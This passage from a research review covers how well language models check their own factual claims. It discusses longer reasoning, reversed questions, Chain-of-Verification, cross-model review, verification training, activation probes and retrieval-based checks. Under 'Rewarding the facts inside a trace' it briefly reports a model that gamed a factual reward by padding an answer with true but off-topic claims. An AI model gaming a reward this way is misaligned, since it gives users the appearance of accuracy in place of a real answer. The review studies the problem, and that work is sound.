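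Thinking longer brought most models little or no consistent gain in accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points between its lowest and highest settings, and 95% of the new mistakes were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

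In one of these traces, the model's guess about when a researcher received an honour went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after it referred to a CV and a website that it couldn't open. The answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe.

They also report that GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through its traces at the highest setting, compared with 46% at the lowest. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning builds on early mistakes. However, the longer traces had over eight times as many tokens, so the model had probably written more text before it first gave the wrong answer.

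### Chains, guesses and missing facts

Thinking works well when the model can already recall each step. Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose the meaning of medical codes. To identify code 57.95, a model can recall the chapter on urinary procedures, then the group from 57.0 to 57.99, then the code for replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when it answered directly and 71.7% when the prompt told it to work through the hierarchy. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% even when asked for only the answer. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it without guidance.

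Reinforcement learning also helps less with questions that a model rarely answers correctly. Yang and colleagues took questions that their models had got wrong and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 more tries. Training fixed about 84% of the questions where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, 52% of those where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared.

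If a fact is missing from the weights altogether, no amount of thinking can restore it. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit for facts that can't be inferred from anything else. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then, however long it thinks,

accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m.

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10, and a model with three bits of information can be right at most 40% of the time. With no information, the formula gives a limit of 10%, but a random guess would be right only about 0.1% of the time. The true limit can therefore be much lower than the formula gives.

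The invented celebrities are different because the weights do contain the information. So more thinking could in principle help with a strict reversal, provided the model generates the right name and checks its guesses accurately.

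## What makes factual checks more reliable?

Factual checks are more reliable when they use information that the first draft lacked. A model that checks a claim using the same memory, with the claim still in its context, will often repeat its mistake. Researchers have tried several remedies but have rarely tested them on reversed questions.

| Remedy | What it adds to the check | Tested on reversed questions? |
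|---|---|---|
| Hiding the draft | No new facts, but less influence from the first answer | Not deliberately, though one task resembles them |
| Using a different model | Another model's memory | No |
| Training the model to check | Practice on answers already marked right or wrong | Only as a type of check question |
| Reading internal activity | Signals that may be missing from the model's words | No |
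| Consulting documents | Evidence from outside the model | Only with the facts already in the prompt |

### Hiding the draft

The best-known method of this kind predates reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), Llama 65B drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and then writes a final answer. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York might list Hillary Clinton. When it then answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it gives Chicago and removes her from the list.

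"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" varied what the model could see while it answered the check questions. In the joint version, the model could still see the draft. In the two-step version, it saw only the questions, and in the factored version, it saw one question at a time. A fourth version added a separate step that compared each new answer with the draft.

| Task and measure | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factored, with comparison |
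|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace (precision) | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | Not tested |
| Wikipedia categories (precision) | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | Not tested |
| Questions with several answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | Not tested | 0.48 | Not tested |
| Biographies (share of facts supported) | 55.9% | 60.8% | Not tested | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but much of the improvement came from deleting claims. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. In the biographies, the best version cut the number of false claims from about seven to three or four, and the number of true claims fell slightly.

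The wording of the check questions mattered too. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias towards yes in newer models.

The birthplace task comes closest to a test of reversed questions. To write the list, the model has to go from a city to people's names, but each check goes from a name to a city, which is probably the more common order in biographies. Only about 17% of the names in the first lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. Gemini's search for the free-diver relied on the same difference. However, nobody controlled whether Llama had learned these facts from name to city or from city to name,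 and a list question is harder anyway because each name has to fit both the profession and the city.

Hiding the draft from a model while it checks its answer can't correct facts it has stored wrongly. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification depends less on the draft's wording but still relies on the same model's stored facts.

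A related idea is to have a model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a model found more errors in its own work this way than in the conversation that had produced it. Song later reanalysed the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) and found an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. The reanalysis left out one run from the original sessions because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, so they may not have come from the model.

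The 150 errors in this test were planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and factual errors were one of five kinds. A reviewer could find many of the other errors by reading the text closely. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that new sessions are a general remedy, but it is weak evidence about checks of stored facts.

### Asking another model

A different model may have learned a fact that the first one lacks. In the same experiment, Song combined one review by the model that wrote the material with one by a different model. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones.

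*PROVE* (2026) compared how well models check their own answers and other models' answers to questions about medical images. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen right answer better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Models scored 72.6% on their own answers and 82.1% on other models' answers. GPT-5.4 scored 80.1% on its own answers, while the three other models scored 64% to 65% on theirs.

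Two models can also store the same false fact. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so checking one model's answer with another may be least independent when both are strong.

### Training a model to check facts

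A model can also be taught when to doubt its memory. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia questions in *Do I Really Know?*. The model answers a question, then answers a related check question without seeing its first answer. It then answers the original question again with the check in view. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it declines to answer.

A stronger model wrote the check questions for the training examples, but the model in training supplied all the answers. The researchers used an answer key to keep only examples in which a right answer survived the check or a wrong answer failed it. They left false answers in the text that the model read but excluded them from the text that it learned to write, because training on them might have strengthened the mistakes the model was supposed to catch.

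The table compares this training with a simpler method, in which a model answers several times and declines if its answers disagree.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Training to check | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Comparing several answers | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 55.5% | 40.5% | 4.0% |
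| Qwen2.5-3B | Training to check | 52.2% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comparing several answers | 14.8% | 1.7% | 83.4% |

Training more than halved the number of wrong answers by making the models decline to answer more often. Neither model gave more right answers than before. Comparing several answers worked almost as well for Gemma, but it didn't work for the small Qwen model, which often failed to detect whether its answers agreed.

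The habit carried over to three sets of factual questions that Gemma-2-9B hadn't been trained on, where the share of its attempted answers that were right rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

Altinisik and colleagues tried nine types of check question, including inverse checks, which reverse the original question. Training with inverse checks alone worked slightly worse than training with rephrased questions. Inverse checks ranked fifth of nine for Gemma-2-2B and last for Gemma-2-9B, and the final method used only the best four types. This may be because a model whose first answer is right can still fail an inverse check if it can't recall the fact in reverse. The test questions weren't reversed, so the study doesn't show whether this training would help models answer reversed questions.

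Models also seem to need examples based on their own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer about 25% of questions after training on examples from a smaller Qwen model, but only 0.3% after training on examples from Gemma-2-9B. The teacher-written traces that Gemini imitated in Chaudhry and colleagues' study may have the same weakness.

In mathematics, training a model only to verify solutions can also improve its answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for correctly judging their own solutions. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training to solve problems, and wrote about a quarter as much text. The two smaller models did slightly better with verification training than with ordinary training.

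The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions also rose, from 45.6% to 62.3%. Training it to solve problems left this accuracy almost unchanged at 46.0%, so practice at answering didn't teach it to check.

These results don't show that the skill transfers to stored facts. All the tests were in mathematics, and Chen, Wang and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other domains. Their method also discards any question for which all the model's sampled answers are wrong. The fine-tuned model in the celebrity experiment never produced the right name, so the method would have had no questions left to train it on.

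### Rewarding the facts inside a trace

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage false facts in a model's reasoning by rewarding individual steps as well as the final answer. They first examined why Qwen3-4B-Instruct got mathematics problems wrong. A larger model found the mistake in each failed trace and, if it was a false fact, turned it into a separate question for the smaller model to answer.

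Of 2,500 problems, 22.8% went wrong because of a fact that the model got right when asked separately, and 3.8% because of a fact it didn't know. Another 7.1% contained a conflict with the context. Excluding those, about 86% of the factual errors were not due to missing knowledge. This is a rough estimate, for mathematics, of the share of factual errors that a second look could correct.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to the surrounding reasoning. They may be right, but a model that recalls a fact correctly only some of the time would also correct some of its mistakes when asked again. Repeating the question with the reasoning still in context would help distinguish the two explanations.

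Their training compares eight attempts at each problem. For each step in an attempt, the model judges whether each of the other seven attempts supports it (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The step's score is

r = Σ αⱼsⱼ,

where sⱼ is the judgement and αⱼ is 0.8 if the other attempt reached the right answer and 0.2 if it didn't. A step that four successful attempts support and two failed ones contradict would score 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2, or 2.8. Training then favours the steps with higher scores.

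On average across seven tests of mathematics and factual accuracy, this method beat the next-best one by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. The share of problems that went wrong because of a known fact fell from 22.8% in the untrained model to 16.9%, though ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced part of the drop. The extra comparisons made training take over 40% longer, and they can't expose a false memory that all eight attempts share. The tests also did not separate reversed questions from the rest.

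Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used web searches to decide the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing long answers. A program split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each one. The reward for the main model was

F / (T + 1) + 0.1 × B,

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise.

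The second part of the reward discourages models from cheating by adding true but off-topic claims. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law. A reward based only on true claims would encourage such answers.

On six sets of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The trained model doesn't need to search when it answers. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, whose training focused more on mathematics and programming, had a lower share of supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 (44.7% versus 55.0%).

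It isn't clear that better checking caused the improvement. The model's traces relied largely on summarising, explaining and comparing, while self-verification and backtracking are more typical of mathematical traces. The model may instead have learned to write claims it was more likely to get right. The evaluation also used the same type of automatic checker as the training, and no people verified the results. None of the six sets was designed to test reversals.

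### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity may distinguish true claims from false ones even when its output doesn't. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTRA, a method for reading this activity. For each layer, INTRA combines the activity for all the tokens in a claim and uses a simple classifier to estimate whether the claim is true. It then combines the estimates from the middle layers, which were the most informative.

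The classifier learned from claims that researchers had marked true or false. The model receives only the claim, without the question or the reasoning that produced it, so INTRA also removes the draft's influence. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked a true claim above a false one, averaged across nine datasets.

| Check | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
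| The model's verdict in words | 74.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| INTRA | 77.7% | 72.8% | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| The model's verdict with search results | 77.7% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

INTRA clearly beat the verbal verdicts only with Llama. Its main advantage is that it needs a single pass through the network and about one-twentieth of the computing time of the search-based check. Using a stronger model helped more than either method. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% from memory alone, higher than any of the small models scored with search results.

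These scores would still be too low for a long search. A score of 73.3% means that a false claim scores higher than a true one 26.7% of the time. If INTRA performed equally well on the 120 celebrities, about 32 wrong names would rank above the right one on average (119 × 0.267). Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't compare facts in their original and reversed orders. The claims they tested were also complete, so the model never had to come up with a missing name.

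### Writing out useful facts

Training can also encourage a model to write down stored facts that would help it answer. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and a few related facts that weren't enough to answer it. The model had to add the missing facts as short statements, each connecting two things. A second model, which the training didn't change, then tried to answer using the expanded list, and the first model received a reward based on that answer.

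Ying and colleagues call this verifiable activation because the added facts are visible and their effect on the answer is measurable. But the reward doesn't test whether the facts are true, so a false statement that led to the right answer would also earn it. Like Ma and Hewitt's reinforcement learning, the method mainly improves recall.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of questions that require several facts rose from 24.2% to 30.0%. In this test, the model received no related facts and had to write them all from memory. Both figures come from the same two-step process, so the improvement came from the training.

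One follow-up test partly resembles a reversed question. The researchers hid the first or last item in a correct statement and asked models to fill it in. Untrained models were much better at supplying the first item than the last. This seems to contradict the reversal curse, but it is weak evidence about strict reversals because the models may have learned the facts in a different order from the one in the statements.

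### Checking against documents

Retrieved documents can correct a false fact stored in a model's weights because they don't depend on those weights. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version of Chain-of-Verification that answers each check question from retrieved documents. If confidence in an answer is low, the system fetches more documents and tries again. *PAVE* (2026) describes a related method that extracts relevant statements from the documents and checks whether they support the draft's conclusion.

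Checking claims against a reliable source can greatly reduce errors when the source covers the subject. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked individual claims against medical guidelines and corrected those that failed. An audit found 284 hallucinations at the first pass. After correction, 32 final answers, or 1.7%, still contained a genuine error. These figures aren't exactly comparable because the first counts hallucinations and the second counts answers. The whole project cost about $50.

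The audit found 113 cases in which two checkers both wrongly rejected a claim. Checkers also missed errors, which tended to involve thresholds, ranges and the strength of a recommendation. A checker can easily find the right passage and still misread a number in it.

Open web searches are less reliable, as the 77.5% average in Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiment suggests. The search may return irrelevant pages, or the model may misjudge relevant ones. Searching can also take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and the delay adds up in long answers. The original checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adapted took about two minutes per answer. They reduced this to less than five seconds by running many steps at once on 32 specialised processors.

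A correction that raises an answer's factual score is of little use if the new answer no longer addresses the question. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes an editing system that raised a score for how well sources supported its answers by 12.9 points on Natural Questions, but preserved the original intent in only 16.0% of cases.

Documents have an advantage over the other remedies for reversed questions. A search for "free-diver who swam with the Kraken" could find a sentence that begins with Dominic Mullins's name, so the model would only have to read the sentence rather than guess the name first. The earlier experiments with facts in the prompt suggest that this would work well, but the researchers supplied the right text, so the models never had to find it.
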